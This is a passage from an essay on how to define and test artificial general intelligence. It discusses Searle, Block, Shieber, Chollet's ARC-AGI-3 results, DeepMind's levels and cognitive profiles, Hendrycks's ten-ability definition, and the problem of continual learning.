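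The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, book and paper might. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and throw it away, so that there would be no system apart from him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, points out that whether this answer succeeds depends on what is in the book. If it were an elaborate manual for translating between Chinese and English, anyone who memorised it would have learned Chinese. Searle needs a book that one could memorise without learning Chinese, and he says very little about what would be in it.

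The robot reply is to connect the computer to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some relation to real dogs and hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more meaningless symbols. This answer is less convincing than it looks, because if symbols get their meaning from their connection to things in the world, Searle might not notice that his had acquired meaning.

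In another reply, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that matches the neurons one for one, and says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. I think intuition is a poor guide here. If copying everything neurons do to one another leaves out understanding, Searle should say what else neurons contribute. He attributes understanding to their causal powers but doesn't specify which ones.

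For the question of AGI, it matters more that Searle grants that the room performs perfectly. His argument doesn't imply that a machine without understanding would fail at any written task. If AGI means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do, the room could qualify, at least on written tasks. Someone who accepts his argument has no less reason to expect that a model that writes good stories can also find the flaw in a lease. The argument matters only to people who think general intelligence requires understanding as well as ability.

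### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation they met or could have met, even if only one of them was intelligent.

Block's example is a machine with a stored reply to everything an interrogator could type in an hour. Its programmers write out every possible hour-long conversation and choose a sensible response at each point, perhaps the one that a person called Aunt Bertha would give. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next line. It would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but few people would call it intelligent. As Shieber puts it, the machine is only a conduit for the intelligence of Aunt Bertha.

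In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other. Then we find out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. The moves are as good as ever, but they are no longer evidence that Jones can play chess. So the process can matter a great deal to how we should interpret a performance, even if we care only about what the performer will be able to do next.

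Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the Aunt Bertha machine lacks intelligence but objects that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not the process that produces it. The machine produces only words that others have given it, like a suitor reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. This argument depends on counting the origin of the words as part of the behaviour, and an interrogator who sees only the words could not tell where they came from.

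### Counting the entries

A more damaging reply is that nobody could build such a machine. To show why, Levesque replaces Chinese with arithmetic. He imagines a person who can't add, in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list. In one version the book is a table. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, the subsection for the third and so on, then copies out the answer at the end, giving the right sum without adding.

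Each ten-digit number has 10^10 possible values, counting those that start with zeros, so the number of possible lists is

(10^10)^20 = 10^200.

The table needs an entry for each possible list. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so every atom would have to store 10^100 entries. The usual estimate for the observable universe is lower, nearer 10^80, so each atom would have to store even more. A partial table of 10^20 entries, which he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

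But another book would work, and it could be as short as a pamphlet. It has a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the numbers column by column, from right to left, and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorised this book would really be adding, even if he had never heard of addition and didn't know what the marks meant. The procedure splits the numbers into parts, works on those and combines the results, and it extends easily to longer lists. He concludes that a person who reliably gives sums of this size, with no outside help, must be adding in some form.

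Whether someone is adding or only looking up answers depends largely on the size of the task. A device storing the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, which is barely possible. Someone who used it to answer questions about single pairs would only be looking up answers. If they used it repeatedly to sum a list of twenty such numbers, Levesque would say that they were adding, with an unusually large table of basic facts.

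Shieber did a similar calculation for conversation. English carries about one bit of information per letter, or five per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of plausible messages by about 32. After roughly 140 words there are more than 10^200. That exceeds his generous estimate of how many bits the universe could store, which assumes one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises. At an ordinary speaking rate, 140 words take less than a minute. Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, reduces the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds, because signals would take too long to cross a very large memory.

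The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers of sixteen bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits of storage. There are that many plausible messages of about nine words, and far more that are longer. So if the model responds sensibly to most longer messages, whatever they are about, it can't be storing a separate answer for each.

An interrogator can try only a few messages, and the machine might happen to have answers to those. Shieber shows how unlikely this is if the interrogator picks the messages at random. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible messages. The chance that it responds sensibly to at least three-quarters of a random sample of k messages is below e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 messages and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

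### What the counting argument leaves open

Shieber admits that the Aunt Bertha machine is logically possible, which is all Block needs to show that intelligence can't simply mean producing sensible replies. But in the actual world, a machine that passes a long and open test must be working out its answers from the parts of the questions. So Block has a good objection to the definition claim, but the counting argument rebuts his objection to the evidence claim. Shieber says that he has refuted only this one argument and that another argument against Turing's test might succeed.

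Working out an answer need not take much intelligence either. A program could store a million stories, find the one whose description best matches a request, and change the names and setting. It would be computing its answers, and it could produce something new for a very large number of requests, but it would fail at any request unlike everything in its store. Levesque accepts that simple tricks can handle restricted conversations, and mentions ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that fooled some people by imitating a psychiatrist. A shallow method of this kind might look much better if it could draw on most of the public internet.

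His calculation also assumes that all the lists are equally likely and that each has exactly one correct sum. Neither assumption holds for fiction, because people's requests are much alike and many different stories would satisfy any one of them. Shieber estimates that there are about 10^45 plausible thirty-word requests, but the same sad story about a fisherman would satisfy a vast number of them. The counting argument therefore rules out shallow methods much more convincingly in mathematics, or in a long interrogation, than in a single short story.

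The person who asks the questions also learns more than someone who reads the answers afterwards. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which the demonstrator keeps to topics that the program can handle. The transcript looks just like that of an honest test. A published story likewise doesn't show whether someone chose its topic to suit the program.

Finally, Levesque argues from sums to conversation by analogy. He can analyse every way of adding twenty numbers that he can think of, but he says "we can only wave our hands" about the book for Chinese. He thinks open-ended conversation must be harder to fake than addition. I find this plausible for a conversation that could turn to any subject, but we can't tell from it how far from its training data a particular model can go before it fails.

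### Originality and creativity

A related worry is that the machine adds nothing of its own. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing pointed out that her view was reasonable given the evidence she had, but that it didn't prove that no machine could be original.

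Turing also considered two variants, the first being that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain that his own original work did not grow from what others taught him. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people who deny this wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act of his own, not to the machine.

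Lovelace's description fits a modern language model badly, because nobody writes down the rules by which it produces a story. Someone could still object that all its ideas come from the people who wrote the training text, but Turing's point about teaching applies here too. Whether a story is original depends on how much it owes to particular earlier stories.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a test in 2001. They thought Turing's test encouraged programmers to trick the judges. A machine passes their Lovelace Test if it produces something and its designers can't explain how it did so from their knowledge of its design, its stored information and its basic functions. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, so the result of a hardware fluke doesn't count.

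It is unclear whether language models pass this test, because it doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be. No language model can pass if it is enough to say that the model learned from stories and generated a likely continuation. But if the designers must trace how the network arrived at a particular plot, almost every model passes, including one that writes badly. Oddly, the test also implies that a machine could lose its originality because its designers had learned more about it, even though its stories stayed the same.

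Psychologists and philosophers have a similar dispute about creativity in general. In 2012 the psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out what they called the standard definition of creativity, which requires originality and effectiveness. People can judge whether a product meets this definition without knowing who or what made it. In 2023 Runco argued that AI had made the definition inadequate. He proposed adding authenticity and intention, and said that AI has only artificial creativity.

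The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Although this sounds like a description of a product, she distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the mind that had them, and whether an idea is new to a mind depends on what that mind had already encountered. She also distinguishes three ways of producing ideas: combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing style allows, and changing the style so that previously impossible ideas become possible. A reader who sees only the finished story may not be able to tell which of these produced it.

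An editor deciding what to publish has good reason to judge the finished work. If we want to know what else a system can do, it matters more whether the plot came from its training data. Runco's requirement of intention doesn't help us find this out, because a writer can intend to write an original story and produce a dull one, and a system without intentions might keep producing good ones.

### The 2026 replies to the argument in *Nature*

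Critics raised several of these objections together in response to the claim by Chen and his co-authors that current language models are AGI. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature*. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), mainly argues that claims of AGI confuse increasingly sophisticated statistical approximation with intelligence.

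Quattrociocchi and colleagues begin by saying that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that others later weakened it to mean good benchmark scores or economically useful work. This fits what Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in 2007 quite well, but not Gubrud's 1997 definition, which concerned industrial and military work. So a practical, work-based meaning is at least as old as the one they defend.

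They next argue that benchmarks test narrow abilities under controlled conditions and that developers can train for them. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. They also cite a study of medical AI in which models still answered correctly when key information was missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the questions. If a model can answer a question about a scan without the scan, its correct answers are poor evidence that it can read scans. This is a strong argument against relying on any single set of scores, although it applies less to problems that nobody had solved before the model did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the familiar reply that the proofs of Erdős's problems mostly use known techniques, and add that some of the problems had stayed open because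 few people had worked on them.

The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite analyses from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. The 2023 analyses predate the models that Chen and his co-authors discuss, and the productivity figure is a forecast. Low returns could also have causes other than the AI's ability, just as a firm would profit little from a brilliant graduate if it gave her no access to its files.

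The main argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. They also say that language models often rate the reliability of news sources as people do but use different criteria, and stay confident when people would withhold judgement. They conclude that similarity in behaviour alone "provides no insight" into whether the underlying processes support things like judgement and reliable generalisation.

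That conclusion is too strong. Some behaviour rules out some processes, as the counting argument shows. We also don't need to look inside a pigeon to learn that it can't reason flexibly about people, because it fails other tasks. Most of the evidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer is also about behaviour: models fail after small changes to a question, are too confident, struggle with long tasks, and need people to set up and correct their work. Some of this may change quickly as developers release new models. The evidence supports wider and less predictable testing of what models do, which a defender of Turing could also accept.

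In a separate letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and his co-authors wrongly treat people and language models alike as black boxes. He argues that we got the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose behaviour we have no other way to explain. But people built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, which he thinks explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He would accept that a system had AGI only if its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

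He is right that knowing how a system works should affect how we interpret its output, as the story of Jones and the grandmasters shows. But copying moves explains Jones's success without any skill at chess. Token prediction doesn't rule out skill in the same way, because it describes what the training rewarded and leaves open what the network had to learn to predict well. Like the Lovelace Test, Vannacci's standard also has the odd consequence that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely in terms of neurons, even though explaining how something thinks needn't rule out that it thinks.

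The philosopher Edward Feser compares computers that seem to think to stage magic. A trick does not become real magic when it is good enough to fool everyone, and in his view a machine designed to imitate thought does not start thinking when the imitation becomes perfect. He is right that a convincing imitation does not by itself prove that a machine thinks, but the comparison fits some abilities better than others. A conjuror who seems to saw a woman in half has not done it, whereas a machine that prints a valid proof has proved the theorem, however it produced the proof. If the same machine prints that it is delighted with the proof, we still don't know whether it feels anything.

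## The view that AGI requires a full range of abilities and the power to learn

Some researchers who judge machines only by what they can do deny that expert work is enough for AGI, because a machine that can prove a new theorem may still be unable to follow a film or remember the proof the next day. They require a system to have all the main mental abilities that people have, to learn new skills as people do, or both. Researchers can check this without settling whether the machine understands its proof, but they have to test it on many other tasks.

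### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed rating AI systems separately on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does to a given standard. Above the lowest level, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To reach the 90th percentile in translation, for example, a system would have to translate better than 90% of the people who can translate. The table shows their levels with some of their examples from 2023 and 2024.

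| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
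| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Morris and colleagues called the fourth level "Virtuoso" until they revised the paper in September 2025.

A program that did nothing but write stories as good as the hypothetical one would be Expert Narrow AI, or perhaps higher, in the same column as a chess computer. A language model is harder to place because it does many other things. Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023 they classed the best language models as Emerging AGI because they thought these models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most tasks, including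 mathematics. A model would get the same rating if it wrote a prizewinning story but did most other things no better than an unskilled person.

The system's rating depends largely on who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The hypothetical story is probably better than what 90% of those adults could write, but it may not be better than the work of 90% of published novelists. Their rule for drawing calls for a comparison with people who have learned to draw, but they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw.

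They think a system in their general column must be able to learn new skills and recognise when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare it for every possible use. But they don't list the tasks a general system must do, or say what share of them it must manage. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than that it reaches one, because it is enough to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. The philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. A system that only wrote stories and reviewed contracts would have no obvious place in the original table.

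Other writers have used "AGI" to mean Competent AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) does so but describes the standard as "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, leaving out the word "skilled". The omission makes the requirement much weaker, since the median adult can't write a publishable story, draft a contract or write a program.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that the 2025 revision still rates AI systems as only Emerging AGI. He lists tasks that he thought the models of the time did worse than almost all people, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites and dealing with someone trying to scam them. He was writing when GPT-5.4 was new, and developers have since released stronger models, so each item needs retesting.

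### Ten abilities worth 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it lists those abilities. Its co-authors include Marcus, who later co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests. That research mainly uses factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually good at repeating lists of words too, both tests probably draw on the same ability. The list adapts ten of the theory's broad abilities to machines. Each has a maximum score of 10%, and a total of 100%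 means AGI.

The table gives their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). The last column shows an invented specialist with full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and zero in every other area.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% |
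| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **40%** |

The specialist might pass exams in a dozen subjects and still get only 40%. This case is artificial because the abilities depend on one another, and a system with no working memory could hardly follow a proof. But GPT-5 was similarly uneven. It got 36 of its 57 points from the specialist's four abilities and none for storing long-term memories, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

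These scores are out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks for every ability. The definition describes tasks rather than setting fixed questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may reach different totals.

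A brilliant story would add almost nothing to a model's score, because writing is worth only 3% and GPT-4 already had full marks for it. The sample task is to write a paragraph on the benefits of regular exercise. This is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of measuring abilities that well-educated people frequently have, since most such people can write a clear paragraph but very few could win a literary prize.

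*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says an important strength of the definition is that it fixes the ten abilities in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. But the definition does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, though it does include some new problems under on-the-spot reasoning. In one, the system has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only whether each attempt was right. This ability is worth 1%, and GPT-5 got 0%.

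Combining the scores also causes problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to taking a simple average, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total can mislead. In their example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. One alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. With nine perfect scores and one zero, the ordinary average is 90% and the geometric mean is 0%. Raising the zero to 10% would raise the ordinary average to 91% and the geometric mean to about 79%. The effect of a small change in one ability can therefore depend heavily on the formula, and the psychology doesn't settle which formula to use. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the separate scores as well as the total.

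A theory of human abilities may also not fit machines. Psychologists grouped the tests by how scores vary from one person to another, and a machine's abilities may not fall into the same groups. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers would need to check whether human tests measure the same thing in a computing system. Still, one can treat the list as a reasonable inventory of what educated people can do, without assuming that the machine's mind has ten corresponding parts.

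### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In a 2026 proposal for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues plot each of a system's abilities separately instead of adding them up. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking. They also include problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties.

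Generation means producing outputs, including text, speech and actions such as moving a robot arm or clicking a mouse. Burnell and colleagues limit it to execution, not deciding what to produce. In the hypothetical story, generation would cover the grammatical sentences and well-chosen words. Planning the plot would come under executive functions, and giving two sisters believable reasons to distrust each other under social cognition. A good story may therefore draw on several faculties, but readers can't tell from the text how much the system relied on each. For example, a model that borrowed its plot from an existing story would have needed little planning.

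Burnell and colleagues propose measuring the faculties in three stages. First, researchers give the system a wide range of tasks that target particular abilities. The questions should be private, the formats and difficulty should vary, and an independent party should check the results. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Third, researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting cognitive profile shows the system's strengths and weaknesses next to the human range.

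The sample should represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of high school in the United States. *Levels of AGI* instead uses skilled adults for comparison. A system could write better than 99% of people who finished high school and still write worse than most professional novelists.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further study, because no sample contains the full range of human ability. They illustrate these cases with invented systems, since many of the necessary tests did not exist. When DeepMind published the proposal in March 2026, it also launched a competition to design tests for the five faculties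 with the largest gaps, which Burnell and colleagues list as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

They do not score creativity separately, partly because the quality of a new kind of work is hard to judge and standards differ between fields. They also note that one can regard novelty and quality as features of intelligent behaviour in general. Instead, they would test what contributes to creativity, including world knowledge, problem solving and coming up with many different ideas. This seems sensible for a general test, though someone could do well on it and still write lifeless stories.

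Burnell and colleagues measure what a system can do, not how it does it, even though words like "attention" and "memory" may suggest otherwise. A system could achieve an excellent profile using methods quite unlike a human brain's. Critics who follow Jefferson or Searle would therefore object to a perfect profile for the same reason they would object to a perfect sonnet.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

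The computer scientist François Chollet thinks that skill can be misleading however many skills one tests. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019, he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to those tasks. Leaving out several refinements, his measure for one task is

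efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalising is difficult when the task requires the system to respond to situations unlike those in its experience.

Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. If they started with the same negligible prior knowledge, the first learned 100,000 times as efficiently. A spectator who watches each play one perfect hand can't tell who learned more efficiently, because the hand shows only their skill.

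A finished story likewise shows how well its author can write but not how many stories the author needed to read first. Language models are trained on an enormous number, so a fine story from one is weak evidence of efficient learning. Chollet could agree that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year, and still say that the faster learner was more intelligent if the two had started level and practised equally hard each year.

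A finished work is more informative if it is produced under controlled conditions. Suppose an editor invents a verse form with odd rules about where numbers and colours may appear, and shows a model one example. If the model writes a good poem in that form later the same day, practice with the form can't explain much of its success, though exposure to other poems may have helped a great deal. But a reader who found the poem in a magazine couldn't judge how efficiently the model had learned the form without knowing, as the editor does, that it was new.

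Chollet's definition is hard to apply because nobody can measure all the relevant knowledge in a trained network. His definition relies on the shortest programs that would produce certain results, and no general procedure exists for finding them. In practice, he and others test learning with tasks that are new to the system and need little specialised knowledge.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the system must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. A player may have to press keys to find out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then reach that goal through several levels.

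ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divides the necessary abilities into exploring, modelling how the game works, setting goals, and planning and acting. A system that excels at describing games could still fail if it didn't explore or if it stuck to a wrong guess about the rules.

At the launch, even the best models scored below 1%, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. That improvement came within six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

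With the Standard harness, the model can keep notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. A person playing under the standard conditions would forget his train of thought after every few moves and have to continue from a notebook.

OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it had been puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low despite having solved long-standing mathematical problems. With OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and compressed older material when the record grew too long, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

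Which score matters depends on what one wants to know. The Standard harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form. They admit that, by the same reasoning, one might conclude that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But remembering one's own reasoning is more like having an ordinary memory than using a calculator, so 99.9% seems a fair measure of what the complete system could do on these games.

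The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage and gives the proper comparison between Astra and Sol as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% would be unfair, because Sol got its score with the Standard harness. On the combinations of games and reasoning settings that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

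OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after the release that he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had also warned that a perfect score on the benchmark would not by itself prove AGI.

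More recent results make the benchmark less useful for comparing the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. For November, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. It doesn't give the harness used for each score, so these scores can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%. Some other models do far better on the older puzzles than on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

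Success on ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence of an ability to learn than a finished story is. The strongest systems can now work out an unfamiliar game without explanation, so a sceptic can no longer assume that an AI that writes good stories couldn't learn a new board game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement that OpenAI published, praised how efficiently it learned.

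But the number of actions measures only the experience a system gets during the game, not its training, which Chollet's formula would also count. Keeping the test games private prevents developers from training on those exact games, but not on thousands of similar ones. The rapid rise in scores may reflect a broad improvement in learning or, to some extent, practice at this kind of game, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Testing systems on new kinds of tasks that developers had no chance to anticipate would help.

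Even a perfect learner of games might have gaps elsewhere. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. If AGI requires a full range of abilities, one system has to have them all, and AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it.

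### Learning after deployment

Working something out during a game is also different from retaining it afterwards. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why lasting learning is difficult for neural networks. Training stores knowledge by adjusting the numbers in the network, and the same numbers help store many things, so teaching the network something new can destroy what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago. In the human brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately from one another, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

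Developers usually train a model in large batches before release. Telling it during a conversation that it did well doesn't change its parameters. Many researchers think a system needs continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills without losing old ones, to be truly general. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more optimistic and said some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

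The case for requiring continual learning comes from how people become good at their jobs. A new fiction editor may know a great deal about stories and still make poor choices for a particular magazine. After a year she knows which writers need encouragement, which kinds of ending the readers dislike and which of her own early judgements were wrong. A system that began every day in the same state couldn't improve in this way, even if its work was excellent from the start. Burnell and colleagues say that robust, adaptive behaviour requires a system to keep learning and retain what it learns, although many current systems learn only during training or within a conversation.

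A harness can provide some of this by putting months of correspondence into the model's context (the text available to it while it works), or by letting it search an archive or keep its own notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness. They think long contexts are inefficient and will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest a real solution might be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model as it works.

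Burnell and colleagues care less about where a system stores its memories. They recommend testing how well it keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. This is more consistent with a definition that concerns only what a system can do. If a model with a notebook can do everything that a model whose numbers change can do, it doesn't matter that the notebook is outside the network.

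Researchers could test whether notes are good enough. They might give a system real editorial work for a month, correct its mistakes, and compare its later decisions on new stories with its first ones. They would also have to check that it hadn't become worse at anything else. Notes would probably work well for facts, such as an author's dislike of semicolons, but less well for skills. If an experienced midwife wrote down everything she had learned in twenty years, a student who read it all would still not be as good a midwife.

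### People who would fail

Requirements for AGI seem too strict if they include abilities that many people lack, because we would hardly say that those people have no general intelligence. Chen and his co-authors reason this way when they claim that AGI can't require more than individual humans can do. This argument raises different problems for requiring a full range of abilities and for requiring the power to learn.

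Nobody would meet the Competent standard if it applied to the whole range of skilled work. A good lawyer may be better than half of all lawyers but is very unlikely to be better than half of all chemists, translators and programmers too. Hendrycks and colleagues set a less demanding standard in any one field, but a blind historian would lose 10% for visual processing and 4% for visual working memory, so could not score above 86%. They acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten abilities, not everyone with a college degree.

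Most people would also score below the median on at least one of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list. If the faculties were independent, the chance of being above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. But people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. If, as an illustration, every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the chance would be 1 in 11. A stronger correlation would raise the chance, but even a perfect correlation would raise it only to 1 in 2.

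One answer is that these standards are meant for machines, not for deciding which people are intelligent. Todd argues that comparing AI with randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. If we want to know whether one system could do the work of lawyers, chemists and translators, we can reasonably compare it with people in each profession, even though no single person could match them all. But a system that fails to meet this standard may still have the kind of general intelligence an ordinary person has.

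For that purpose, a low minimum for each faculty would be fairer than a high one. If a system only had to do better than the bottom 1% of people on each of the ten faculties, about 90% of people would pass even if the faculties were independent, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90. More would pass if the faculties were positively correlated. A machine could still fail to meet a low minimum. Nearly everyone can remember some of what happened yesterday, but Hendrycks and colleagues judged that GPT-5 had no appreciable ability to store long-term memories.

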